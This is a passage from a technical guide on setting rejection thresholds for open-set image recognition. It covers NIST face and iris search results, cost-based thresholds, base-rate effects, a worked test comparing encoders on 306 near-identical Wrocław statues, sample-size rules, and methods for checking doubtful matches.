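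The two measure different things. Friedman and colleagues simulated people with ten numerical features, each measured on two occasions. They compared everyone's first measurements with everyone's second and calculated the EER over all the comparisons. Doubling the number of people, N, produces about four times as many comparisons, but the share that reach a given threshold, p, stays the same.

In a search, however, a single false match is enough to spoil the result, and a larger gallery provides more opportunities for one. In the same simulation, the right person ranked first in about 58 per cent of searches with 1,000 people in the gallery, but in less than 15 per cent with 64,000. The decline was linear in the logarithm of the gallery size, and using more features per person counteracted it. Every search was for someone in the gallery, so the simulation measured confusion between enrolled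 people and not the acceptance of strangers, but a larger gallery makes both more likely.

A per-comparison EER is therefore a poor basis for choosing a search threshold. If the EER is 1 per cent, p is 1 per cent at the EER threshold, and the formula gives an FPIR of 63 per cent for a gallery of only 100 classes.

As the gallery grows, the operator has to raise the threshold to hold the FPIR steady, and some correct matches of known objects then fall below it. Grother and colleagues found in 2021 that this effect was modest for faces. Enlarging the gallery from 640,000 to 12 million people increased FNIR much less than letting the enrolled photographs age by up to 18 years. They also note that some algorithms adjust their scores automatically as the gallery grows, so the operator doesn't need to change the threshold.

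### NIST's one-to-many results

NIST compares search algorithms by fixing the FPIR and reporting the FNIR. Its current iris evaluation no longer uses equal error rates because, according to NIST, they correspond to thresholds far from those used in practice.

A threshold can add very few misses when the scores of known and unknown people barely overlap, as in iris results that NIST updated in May 2026. One algorithm searched a gallery of 500,000 people using both eyes. With no threshold, it failed to rank the right person first in 0.37 per cent of searches. FNIR was 0.51 per cent at an FPIR of 1 per cent and 0.61 per cent at an FPIR of 0.1 per cent. Making the FPIR limit ten times stricter therefore raised FNIR by about 0.1 percentage points, which is close to the measurement uncertainty. With only one eye, FNIR at an FPIR of 1 per cent was 1.2 per cent.

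The best iris algorithm in a 2018 NIST evaluation had a false negative identification rate of 0.67 per cent at a false positive identification rate of 0.1 per cent, in a gallery of 160,000 people. An access gate using that threshold would turn away about one enrolled person in 150. A newer algorithm, tested in a separate evaluation, missed slightly fewer people in a gallery three times as large, although the two evaluations used different images.

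The 2021 face results had a much steeper trade-off. For the two best algorithms, FNIR stayed fairly flat until the FPIR fell to about 1 in 400, then rose quickly. Grother and colleagues noted that ten-fingerprint searches did not have this problem. Collections of manufactured objects probably behave more like faces than irises, because product ranges contain many near-duplicates.

Better images can reduce misses without any change in the threshold. In the iris tests, discarding the 1 per cent of searches with the poorest images reduced FNIR by almost 20 per cent. An operator could get a similar effect by asking for another photograph when the first is blurred.

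NIST also tests face recognition in video, where people may never look at the camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best miss rates from 2015 and 2024 on the same footage, allowing a fixed number of false positives in each comparison.

| Footage | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
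| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The highest miss rate in 2024 was on the journalism footage, which had one of the smallest galleries. The footage often shows faces turned far to the side, and the enrolled photographs are also uncontrolled, so image quality mattered more here than gallery size.

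Hom and colleagues could not give an FPIR for the 2015 tests because nobody knew how many people appeared in the footage. For newer videos, they know the number and count each person once, even if the software loses track of someone and searches several times. The same rule is sensible for objects. A hairdryer that stays in view for ten seconds at 25 frames per second has 250 chances to pass the threshold, so an FPIR measured on single photographs would be too low. Some operators may find false alarms per hour easier to use. The arena footage lasted about 133 hours, so 200 false positives is about one every 40 minutes.

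### Choosing the threshold from costs

To use the calibration procedure, the operator must already know what FPIR is tolerable. Chow's rule, from statistical work on classifiers that can decline to answer, instead sets the threshold from the losses assigned to the possible outcomes.

Suppose accepting a wrong match has a loss of 100, rejecting any match has a loss of 1, and accepting a correct match has no loss. If the best match has probability e of being wrong, accepting it has an average loss of 100e. The system should accept the match only when 100e is less than 1, which means the chance of error is below 1 per cent. For other losses, the limit on e is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from accepting a wrong match.

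This version gives every rejection the same penalty, even when the object really is unknown. Penalising only the rejection of known objects changes the limit to 1 in 101, which makes almost no difference.

The 1 per cent limit applies to the chance of error for each query. It does not mean an FPIR of 1 per cent. A cosine similarity of 0.84 isn't a probability, so the operator has to convert it, using the two score distributions from the calibration and an estimate of how common known objects are. Suppose a score near 0.84 is r times as likely for a known object as for an unknown one, and a share q of all queries are known. Ignoring confusions between known classes, the odds that the object is known are:

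r × q / (1 − q)

For the chance of error to be below 1 per cent, these odds must be better than 99 to 1. If half of all queries are known, a score is acceptable when r is above 99. If only one query in 10,000 is known, r must be above about 990,000. A few thousand test photographs are too few to show that a score is a million times as likely for known objects as for unknown ones.

### When known objects are rare

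Suppose 100,000 objects pass a camera and only 10 belong to classes in the gallery. The system has an FPIR of 0.1 per cent and correctly names 90 per cent of known objects.

- Of the 99,990 unknown objects, about 100 get a false match.
- Of the 10 known objects, 9 get the right name.

About 92 per cent of the names it gives are therefore wrong, even though it handles 99.9 per cent of unknown objects correctly.

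With the costs from the last example, the 100 false matches cost 10,000 and the missed object costs 1. A system that always answered "unknown" would miss all ten known objects, at a total cost of only 10. To do better while finding nine of the ten, the recogniser would need an FPIR below about one in a million.

The system can still be useful if a false match only means that a person spends a minute checking an object. It reduces 100,000 possible inspections to 109 and finds nine of the ten objects. This only works if the person catches the false matches. A later section examines how police forces choose thresholds and review the results.

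Shops that look for a few people among all their customers have a similar imbalance. Hom and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which reported in 2023 that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had generated thousands of false-positive matches.

The share of known objects in the calibration photographs doesn't need to match the share in use, because FPIR is calculated only from unknown objects and FNIR only from known ones. But the operator needs a realistic estimate of the share in use before deciding which FPIR is low enough.

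### One threshold or one per class

A single threshold suits a gallery where a given score means the same thing for every class. This assumption can fail badly. Grother reports false match rates that differ by a factor of about 15 between men from different countries at the same threshold. The alternative is to give each class, or even each reference, its own threshold.

*Data-specific Adaptive Threshold for Face Recognition and Authentication* (Chou, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives each enrolled photograph a threshold equal to its highest similarity to any photograph of a different person. The system accepts a query only if its similarity to the best-matching photograph reaches that photograph's threshold. When someone new joins the gallery, the system updates the thresholds of the existing photographs.

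They tested the method by presenting photographs one at a time in random order, starting with an empty gallery. For each photograph, the system had to name the person or answer "intruder" before enrolling the photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten random orders. The last column gives the share of queries showing someone not yet enrolled, which is the number of people divided by the number of photographs.

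| Dataset | One fixed threshold | Threshold per photograph | Queries showing a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 54.0 | 76.5 | 43% |
| Adience | 80.6 | 84.3 | 12% |
| Color FERET | 80.7 | 83.8 | 9% |

The gain was largest where new people were most common, but the comparison disadvantaged the fixed threshold. Chou and colleagues chose that threshold by testing how well it could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. They then used it to search a gallery that grew to thousands of photographs, giving each stranger thousands of chances to match. On LFW, the fixed threshold's accuracy was 54 per cent, close to the 57 per cent of queries that showed enrolled people, so it may have accepted almost everyone. A single threshold calibrated on searches, and raised as the gallery grew, might have closed much of the gap.

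The method also has weaknesses with a small gallery. If the object most similar to a drill reference is a kettle that scores 0.40, the reference's threshold is 0.40, and both the hairdryer and the impact driver pass as drills. Once the operator enrols an impact driver that scores 0.86 against the reference, the threshold rises to 0.86 and some real drills fail. A single drill photograph mislabelled "kettle" could raise it to 0.95.

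Setting a separate threshold for each class from stand-in unknowns avoids some of these problems but needs much more data. With 200 classes and 2,000 unknown searches, each class is the best match for about ten unknowns on average, which is far too few to measure an FPIR of 1 per cent. The same searches are enough to set a rough global threshold. A practical compromise is to start with one threshold and raise it only for classes, or groups of similar classes, that produce unusually many false matches. The operator then needs to check the raised thresholds on new stand-ins, because some classes will have produced extra matches by chance.

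Another reason to use separate thresholds is that some mistakes do more harm than others, and this reason applies even when each class's scores can't be estimated precisely. In a warehouse where misidentified objects go to the wrong shelf, mistaking something for a tape measure wastes a few minutes. Mistaking a full gas cylinder for an empty one could injure someone, so "empty gas cylinder" should have a much stricter threshold.

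## Testing the rejection, with 306 near-identical statues as the worked example

After setting a threshold, an operator needs a separate test of how often the system names objects it should reject. The bronze dwarf statues of Wrocław make this test demanding, because many belong to series in the same style. Kargın collected 1,691 photographs of 306 of them from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive, and named the collection Doppeldwarf-306. Each statue has at least three photographs.

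### Testing each photograph twice

Kargın used every photograph as a query twice, once with the statue known and once with it unknown. For the first search, the gallery held the other 1,690 photographs, including at least two of the same statue. For the second, Kargın removed every photograph of that statue from the gallery.

The invented scores below show what this does to two photographs, one clear and one dim.

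| Query | Tested as | Best statue | Second-best statue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | known | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Clear photograph | unknown | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Dim photograph | known | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dim photograph | unknown | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Removing the right statue from the gallery makes the second-best match the best one. A top-1 threshold low enough to accept the dim photograph when its statue is in the gallery (0.70) also accepts the clear photograph when its statue has been removed (0.74). A margin threshold of 0.05 gives the right answer in all four cases.

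The same photographs serve as both known and unknown queries, so differences in sharpness or lighting between two sets of pictures can't explain the result. If all the unknowns came from a different camera, a system might seem to reject unknown objects when it was really reacting to the camera.

Kargın set the threshold for each statue using only known queries of the other 305. The threshold was the score that 90 per cent of those queries reached, so no photograph was tested against a threshold it had been used to set. This method fixes the share of known queries that the system accepts and then measures the FPIR, the reverse of the calibration procedure in the previous section.

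Duplicate pictures would spoil such a test, because after one statue was removed, an exact copy of the query could remain in the gallery under another name. Kargın found 36 files that appeared under more than one statue's name, usually because a group of figures and one of its members shared a photograph, and deleted all the copies. Two groups still overlap with their own members, but these classes contain only 36 photographs in total, too few to explain most of the false acceptances. *ILIAS*, a test collection of 1,000 particular objects, avoids hidden copies by including only objects that first appeared after 2014, so its 100 million older background photographs can't show them.

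### Naming the right statue

Kargın compared thirteen frozen encoders without training any on the statues. The table first gives the percentage of known queries for which the right statue ranked first, in the standard test and with every photograph by the query's photographer removed. The next column gives the average loss in percentage points each time the number of statues in the gallery doubled. The last column shows how well rejection by the margin worked.

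| Encoder | Right statue first | Photographer removed | Loss per doubling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RADIOv3 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 0.6 | 0.947 |
| DINOv3 | 94.4 | 85.2 | 0.7 | 0.959 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 0.8 | 0.927 |
| DINO | 92.0 | 74.4 | 0.9 | 0.946 |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 0.916 |
| AIMv2 | 90.7 | 74.0 | 1.1 | 0.922 |
| ViT trained on labels | 89.4 | 62.5 | 1.3 | 0.917 |
| CLIP B/16 | 87.7 | 63.6 | 1.5 | 0.895 |
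| EVA-02 | 84.5 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 0.864 |
| CLIP B/32 | 82.9 | 54.1 | 2.1 | 0.852 |
| I-JEPA | 55.6 | 34.2 | 5.6 | 0.677 |
| BEiT | 52.8 | 20.7 | 5.6 | 0.667 |
| MAE | 46.8 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 0.616 |

The three weakest encoders learned by predicting hidden parts of pictures. Features learned this way usually need fine-tuning before they work well in a nearest-neighbour search, so these results don't show that the encoders are poor in general.

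Encoders that named more statues correctly also tended to reject better. The correlation between the first and last columns is above 0.99, and it is still about 0.97 without the three weakest encoders. But DINO rejected better than DINOv2 despite being less accurate.

DINOv2 lost accuracy at a steady rate as the gallery grew. If the trend continued, it would lose a further 2.7 points with a gallery ten times as large. CLIP B/32 lost 1.8 points per doubling in small galleries and 2.5 in large ones, so a forecast based on its average loss would be too optimistic. These losses come from mistaking one enrolled statue for another, and are in addition to the extra false acceptances that a larger gallery causes.

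The most frequent individual confusions were between lookalikes, especially three groups of pillar dwarves on different streets. But only 14 per cent of DINOv2's 116 errors were confusions within a family of similar statues, and statues in such families had almost the same error rate as the rest. Other errors involved statues that filled only a small part of the picture.

With both encoders frozen, averaging each statue's references into one prototype instead of keeping them all lowered accuracy from 93.1 to 85.1 per cent for DINOv2 and from 82.9 to 74.6 per cent for CLIP B/32.

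### New photographers and few references

A visitor using a phone guide would be a new photographer, but two people took 67 per cent of the pictures in this collection. Kargın therefore repeated the test, matching each query only against other people's photographs. This left 1,157 usable queries, because 125 of the statues had been photographed by only one person. DINOv2's accuracy on these queries fell from 94.2 to 81.8 per cent.

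Most of the fall came from having fewer references. When Kargın removed the same number of references at random, accuracy was 84.5 per cent, which leaves about 2.6 points for the change of photographer. That change lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for CLIP B/32 and by 1.7 points for DINOv3, a drop too small to distinguish from zero in a collection of this size.

The next table groups the same queries by how many references to the right statue remained.

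| References left | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 69.6 |
| 2 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| 6 or more | 92.2 | 92.9 |

The groups contain different statues, and statues with many photographs may be easier to photograph well, so the table may overstate the benefit of extra references. The first figure is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 51 to 70 per cent. Even so, one photograph per class looks like a poor basis for a gallery, whatever the encoder.

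### Rejecting statues missing from the gallery

Kargın compared top-1 similarity with the margin between the two best-matching statues as rules for accepting a query. The table gives the percentage of unknown queries each rule accepted when it accepted 90 per cent of known queries.

| Encoder | Accepted by top-1 | Accepted by margin | AUROC, top-1 | AUROC, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 21.6 | 7.7 | 0.926 | 0.959 |
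| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 19.6 | 0.896 | 0.927 |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8 | 27.7 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| CLIP B/32 | 67.4 | 59.1 | 0.806 | 0.852 |

With the two DINO models, the margin cut false acceptances by about half or more. The choice of encoder mattered as much. DINOv3 correctly identified only 1.3 percentage points more queries than DINOv2, but with the margin it accepted less than half as many unknowns. A third rule, similarity to the fifth-closest photograph, accepted more than 80 per cent of unknowns with all four encoders, because most statues have too few photographs for this rule to work.

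DINOv3 had an AUROC of 0.959, but at the threshold that accepts 90 per cent of known queries it still named about 130 of the 1,691 unknown ones, or 7.7 per cent. The AUROC means that an average of 4.1 per cent of unknown queries score higher than a given known query, and this average combines easy and hard known queries. For example, if an average of 1 per cent of unknowns outscore a query from the top 90 per cent of known queries, and 32 per cent outscore one from the bottom 10 per cent, the overall average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 32 = 4.1 per cent. The threshold lies on the border between these two groups, where the share of unknowns above it can easily be 7.7 per cent.

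Rejection was also worse when the photographer was new. With DINOv2 and top-1 similarity, the AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.798. Having fewer references probably caused part of this fall too. Removing a known query's closest reference lowers its score but doesn't lower the scores of unknowns. Kargın doesn't break the rejection results down by number of references, so the size of this effect is unclear.

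Matching small details improved naming but did little for rejection. Kargın used software that finds corresponding points in two photographs and checks whether one change of viewpoint could explain them. The best version, applied to the top ten candidates, raised DINOv2's accuracy with new photographers from 81.8 to 85.5 per cent. Checking only the 30 per cent of queries with the smallest margins still gave 85.3 per cent. For rejection, adding the number of matching points to DINOv2's similarity score raised the AUROC by only 0.011 when the photographer's other pictures were in the gallery. With a new photographer, the number of matching points alone had an AUROC of 0.707, against 0.798 for cosine similarity.

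### Counting only correct names

Kargın warns that the 90 per cent of known queries accepted in these tests include confusions. CLIP B/32 ranked the right statue first in only 82.9 per cent of searches, so at least 7 per cent of known queries must have been accepted with the wrong name. DINOv3 confused 94 known queries, so the share it named correctly lies between 84.4 per cent, if its threshold accepted all the confusions, and 90 per cent, if it rejected them all. The true figure is probably closer to 90, because confusions tend to have small margins.

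If a query's best match is the wrong statue even when the right one is in the gallery, removing the right one leaves the top-1 similarity unchanged. For such queries, we can't use that score to determine whether the right statue is in the gallery.

The correct classification rate (CCR) excludes confusions. For a threshold t, it is:

CCR(t) = known queries whose right class ranks first with a score of at least t / all known queries

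*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, adapted from a similar curve in face recognition. It plots CCR against the false positive rate, which for gallery searches is the FPIR. Lowering the threshold moves the system along the curve towards more correct names and more false acceptances. With no threshold, the CCR equals closed-set accuracy, so a system that often confuses its known classes can't reach a high CCR at any threshold.

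Many researchers report the area under this curve, which is the probability that a random known query both gets the right name and scores higher than a random unknown one. In the workbench example from the first section, the kettle that the system took for a mug outscored the hairdryer, which helped raise the AUROC to 0.5. The area under the OSCR curve is only 0.33 because the kettle got the wrong name, so outscoring the hairdryer doesn't count as a success.

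In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues prefer this area to AUROC because AUROC does not depend on which class the system names. But like AUROC, the area includes thresholds that no operator would use. A CCR at a single FPIR is easier to act on. This rate, also called the true positive identification rate, equals one minus the FNIR if only the first-ranked match counts. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports it at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which would be too lenient for many uses. In their vein study, Pilarek and colleagues reported the true positive rate with the false positive rate limited to 1 and 0.1 per cent.

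A system that performs well under a loose limit on false positives can fail under a strict one. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it with Devanagari letters as unknowns. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the network named 90 per cent of the digits correctly. At 1 per cent it named 8 per cent of them, and at 0.1 per cent it named none.

### How many unknown queries a test needs

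A test with no false acceptances doesn't show that the FPIR is zero. If the true FPIR is p and the searches are independent, the probability that n unknown searches all end in rejection is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5 per cent of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, explains this "rule of 3", which works well for about 30 searches or more. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

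| Unknown searches, all rejected | Highest FPIR still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 306 | 1% |
| 1,691 | 0.18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting a claim of 0.1 per cent takes at least 3,000 searches, and about 4,700 if there is a single false acceptance. A system with a true FPIR of exactly 0.1 per cent would get through 3,000 searches without an error only 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for a system with a true FPIR of 0.01 per cent. A supplier who wants to pass reliably therefore needs a system much better than the claim.

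Measuring the FPIR takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. Iyer also describes a "rule of 30", by which the measured rate is within 30 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence, after about 30 errors. At an FPIR of 0.1 per cent, getting 30 errors takes about 30,000 searches with unknown objects.

Both rules assume independent trials, and Iyer warns that the rule of 30 has no mathematical justification when a test reuses the same enrolled people. The statue photographs are not fully independent either, because several photographs of one statue often come from the same person on the same day. If each photograph counted as a separate trial, 1,691 rejections in a row would support an FPIR below 0.18 per cent. If all the photographs of each statue behaved alike, the test would contain only 306 independent trials, and the limit would be about 1 per cent.

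Kargın dealt with this by resampling whole statues, drawing 306 at random with repeats allowed and recalculating the results 10,000 times, with a new draw each time. The AUROC for DINOv3's margin was between 0.949 and 0.967 in the middle 95 per cent of the results. For naming accuracy, the intervals were only slightly wider than those that treat every photograph as independent. An operator can use the same method by resampling kinds of tool instead of photographs.

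A test report should therefore include an upper limit as well as the measured rate. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) apply this principle to devices that check one person's claimed identity, whose false acceptance rate must be below 1 in 10,000 at the upper end of an 80 per cent confidence interval. The vendor must also fix the threshold before testing, and the laboratory measures false rejections at the same threshold, so the vendor can't pass one test with a strict threshold and the other with a lenient one.

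### Counting false detections

Most of the tests described so far start with a picture of an object that someone has already found. In use, a detector crops the image, and it may crop a shadow or an empty patch of bench. The recogniser should label these crops "unknown" too.

*Watchlist Challenge* (Kasım, Boult and colleagues, 2024) tested the two stages together on photographs of students walking around a university campus. The watch-list held 1,000 people with ten face crops each. The test set had 20,534 pictures with 57,368 labelled faces, about 45 per cent of them unknown. Any detection that hardly overlapped a labelled face also counted as an unknown query.

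They counted false identifications per picture instead of using FPIR, because a bad detector can lower FPIR. If one detector produces 1,000 background crops and the recogniser accepts 10 of them, the FPIR is 1 per cent. If another produces only 10 background crops and the recogniser accepts 5, the FPIR is 50 per cent, even though the second system gives half as many wrong names.

The table gives the percentage of watch-list faces that four of the systems named correctly at each limit on false identifications per picture.

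| System | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 11.1 | 31.6 | 74.3 | 92.1 |
| DERMALOG F3Y640L | 16.4 | 37.0 | 72.3 | 79.0 |
| DaliFace | 3.6 | 28.6 | 74.4 | 86.7 |
| MagFace (baseline) | 7.2 | 31.4 | 62.3 | 70.9 |

At the limit of 0.01, a camera that takes one picture a second would produce 36 false identifications an hour, and the best of these systems still missed more than 60 per cent of the watch-list faces. The camera would produce a false identification every second at the most lenient limit, where AdaFace looks excellent.

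DERMALOG's commercial system did well at the strict limits partly because it discards faces with poorly visible features before matching. As a result, it can name at most about 79 per cent of watch-list faces at any threshold. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong names might accept missing the rest.

A detector with low thresholds can add many queries. Kasım and colleagues lowered their baseline's detection thresholds to find blurred and partly hidden faces. Without a recognition threshold, the baseline made 25.6 false identifications per picture, although the average picture had only about 1.3 unknown faces. Nearly all the rest must have come from crops that didn't match a labelled face.

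How well a recogniser rejects background crops does not show how well it rejects unknown objects. At a threshold low enough to keep all its correct matches, DaliFace still rejected 36 per cent of false detections but only about 2 per cent of unknown faces. An operator should run the detector on pictures of the empty workbench, add the resulting crops to the test, and report separate error rates for these crops and for unknown objects.

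### Test designs that flatter the system

The choice of unknowns can change a test result more than improving the recogniser does. Dhamija and colleagues tested the same digit network with three sets of unknown images. For each set, the table gives the percentage of digits the network classified correctly at two false positive rates.

| Unknown images | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
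|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 92.9 | 86.2 |
| Printed letters | 49.5 | 34.0 |
| Handwritten Devanagari letters | 7.8 | 0 |

A developer who tested only with photographs would conclude that the network rejects unknowns well. The network was unusually simple, with embeddings of only two numbers, so the differences may be smaller for a modern encoder.

A test with few classes can also favour the wrong method. Van den Bergh and colleagues studied networks that learn from outside images to give unknown objects shorter embeddings. These networks did very well with four known classes but could do worse than an ordinary network on large sets of ImageNet classes. The outside images in the harder large tests resembled some of the known classes, so training shortened the embeddings of those classes too. The small tests lacked this resemblance, so they did not reveal the problem.

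Choosing gallery objects at random can make a test too easy. A phone guide might compare a photograph only with statues near the user, so Kargın simulated galleries of ten statues. DINOv2 identified the right statue in 96.9 per cent of searches when the other nine were random and 96.2 per cent when they were its nearest neighbours. All thirteen encoders did better with random galleries, and the difference for CLIP B/32 was 2.1 points. Confused pairs were about twice as likely as other competing pairs to stand within 100 metres of each other. Similar tools are probably also kept on the same shelf.

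(Using location as a weight worked better than restricting the gallery. Adding a bonus for nearby statues raised DINOv2's accuracy from 93.4 to 98.7 per cent for a simulated user 25 metres away, but Kargın did not test its effect on rejection.)

A test is also easier when its references and queries come from the same photographer or session. Earlier editions of the Watchlist Challenge drew both at random from the same pictures, which led to unrealistic matches between photographs taken under identical conditions. The 2024 edition took each person's watch-list photographs from one sequence and, where it could, used other sequences for the test. In the statue collection, only 51 queries are known to come from phones. The strongest encoders identified these correctly about 5 percentage points less often than photographs from cameras, but the estimate is rough because the sample is so small.

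Tuning the threshold on the test set hides another source of error. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) reports two figures separately for recognising radio transmitters. One is the false acceptance rate at a threshold chosen afterwards to accept 90 per cent of the known test signals. The other uses a threshold fixed beforehand on signals from the original receiver. Only the second shows how the system would perform if an operator moved it to a new receiver without recalibrating it.

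Kasım and colleagues made the same comparison for faces by setting thresholds on their validation pictures and applying them to the test pictures. Some systems produced about as many false identifications as intended, while others were far off. Rankings that used thresholds chosen on the test pictures would not have shown this difference.

Kargın's thresholds avoid the most obvious form of this mistake because they come from other statues. But those statues belong to the same collection, the photographers are mostly the same, and Kargın made some design choices while looking at the results for these queries. The 7.7 per cent false acceptance rate may therefore underestimate the rate for visitors' own snapshots. A city launching such a guide would need to fix its threshold first and then test it on new photographs by visitors, including many of statues left out of the gallery.

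## Checking doubtful matches and deferring them

Even the best combination of encoder and scoring rule wrongly gave names to some unknown statues, and a stricter threshold would have rejected more known ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires more information about the query, which can come from other encoders, other references, small details in the picture or another photograph. The system can also refer doubtful cases to a person.

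### Agreement between encoders

Separately trained encoders tend to return the same match for a known object, because its own references are the closest match for all of them. For an unknown object, each encoder may return a different lookalike. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues accepted a match only if ten encoders all ranked the same person first, a rule with no threshold to calibrate.

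The encoders were ten copies of AdaFace with the same design and training photographs, differing only in their random starting weights. The queries were recent mugshot-style photographs of 2,123 Black men. The researchers ran each search twice, once with the man's older photographs in the gallery and once without them. They used nine galleries of 2,500 to 12,926 people, with one to four photographs per person. Each query came in four versions: the original, a blurred copy, and two copies shrunk to 18 × 18 or 14 × 14 pixels and then enlarged. This made 36 combinations of gallery and image quality.

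For comparison, they applied two kinds of threshold to the scores of single encoders. They set the fixed threshold once, on original images, at the point where the two error rates were equal. They re-tuned the other for each of the 36 combinations using the correct answers, which no working system would have. The table shows the results for the gallery of 12,926 people with two photographs each. Each cell gives the percentage of known faces accepted, then the percentage of unknown faces rejected.

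| Query images | Ten encoders agree | Fixed threshold | Re-tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 93.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| Blurred | 86.3 / 97.3 | 33.0 / 100 | 91.1 / 91.0 |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 84.2 / 96.7 | 33.0 / 100 | 89.5 / 89.2 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 33.0 / 98.4 | 0.9 / 100 | 64.4 / 65.1 |

The fixed threshold worked almost perfectly on original images but, in every gallery, accepted fewer than 2 per cent of known faces at 14 × 14 pixels. The best threshold averaged 0.49 for original images and 0.32 for the smallest ones, so no single value could suit both.

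On degraded images, agreement and the re-tuned threshold were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. At 14 × 14 pixels, agreement missed more than half of the known faces in every gallery but rejected at least 97 per cent of the unknown ones. The re-tuned threshold accepted 63 to 72 per cent of known faces, but also 28 to 38 per cent of unknown ones. When agreement accepted a known face, it gave the right name at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 84 per cent for the re-tuned threshold.

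The comparison of names gives agreement an advantage, because agreement accepted far fewer known faces, and these were probably the easier ones. Agreement also used ten encoders, while each threshold used the scores of only one. A threshold on the average of all ten scores would have been a fairer comparison.

When the photographs were clear, original images, agreement accepted 6 to 8 per cent of unknown faces, while both thresholds accepted less than 1 per cent. An operator can lower this rate by adding encoders, but can't set it to a chosen FPIR. With only two encoders and one photograph per person, both encoders returned the same wrong person in 35 per cent of searches. Random picks would have matched about once in 13,000 searches, so these copies evidently share many of their mistakes.

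More varied encoders might share fewer mistakes, but Pangelinan and colleagues did not test this. A rule that requires every encoder to agree cannot name more objects correctly than its least accurate encoder does alone. On the statues, for example, a rule that included CLIP B/32 would be limited to the number CLIP B/32 names correctly.

Small galleries are also a problem. The workbench gallery contains only mugs, kettles and drills, and a hairdryer looks most like a drill, so ten good encoders would probably all return "drill". A plain threshold of 0.75 rejects that hairdryer. In the face study, too, agreement rejected the fewest strangers in the gallery of 2,500 people. Very large galleries may also cause errors because they are more likely to contain a lookalike that every encoder ranks first. The largest gallery in the study had about a thousandth as many people as the one NIST used.

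The study covered one demographic group and artificial damage, so it doesn't show how the rule performs on turned heads or partly covered faces. Ten encoders also take about ten times as much computing per query as one, and the gallery must store ten sets of embeddings.

### The ranks of the other references

If the gallery holds several photographs of each class, one encoder can provide a similar check by showing how highly the matched class's other photographs rank. Suppose the gallery holds five photographs each of mugs, kettles and drills. For a photograph of an enrolled drill, the drill references might take the top five places. For a photograph of a hairdryer, one drill reference might rank first because both pictures have the same angle and background, while the other drills rank 6th, 9th, 11th and 13th.

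In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues used this pattern for faces. They trained a small neural network to predict whether the person in the query was enrolled, using the ranks of three other photographs of the best-matching person. The training searches included some with the right person in the gallery and some without. In one group of clear photographs, when another picture of the best-matching person ranked second, the chance that the person in the query was enrolled was about 85 per cent.

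With AdaFace and original photographs of Black men, the network gave the right answer in 97.7 per cent of searches, half of which were for people not enrolled. A threshold on the highest score was right in 71.4 per cent, but Bhatta and colleagues had set it for an FPIR of 1 in 10,000, so almost all of its errors must have been missed known faces. The agreement study used the same photograph collection, encoder design and demographic group, and a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was right in over 99 per cent of its searches. The ranks therefore don't seem to beat a well-chosen threshold on clear images.

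They may help more on poor images. The network was right for 97.4 per cent of blurred queries and 93.3 per cent of those reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Combining each person's gallery photographs with a learned weighting gave 92.8 and 93.5 per cent respectively. Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of damage and each demographic group, so a working system would first have to recognise the type of damage. The method also depends on the encoder. With the older FaceNet, accuracy on low-resolution queries was close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

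The check needs at least two references per class, and accuracy levelled off at four. It is also better suited to recognising individuals than kinds of object. A stranger may resemble one photograph of an enrolled person by chance, because of an expression or a beard, but an impact driver resembles drills in general. Its five closest references would probably all be drills, just as they would be for a real drill.

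### Checking local details

An embedding summarises the whole picture, so it can miss a small part that distinguishes two objects. Geometric checking compares the details directly and tests whether they are in consistent positions:

1. Find distinctive points in both pictures, such as the corner of a label, and describe the small patch around each one with numbers.
2. Pair up the points whose descriptions are most similar. A common rule keeps a pair only if each point is the other's closest match.
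3. Choose four pairs at random and calculate the change of viewpoint that would move those four points from one picture to their partners in the other.
4. Apply the same change to all the other points and count how many land close to their partners. These pairs are called inliers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the change of viewpoint with the most inliers.

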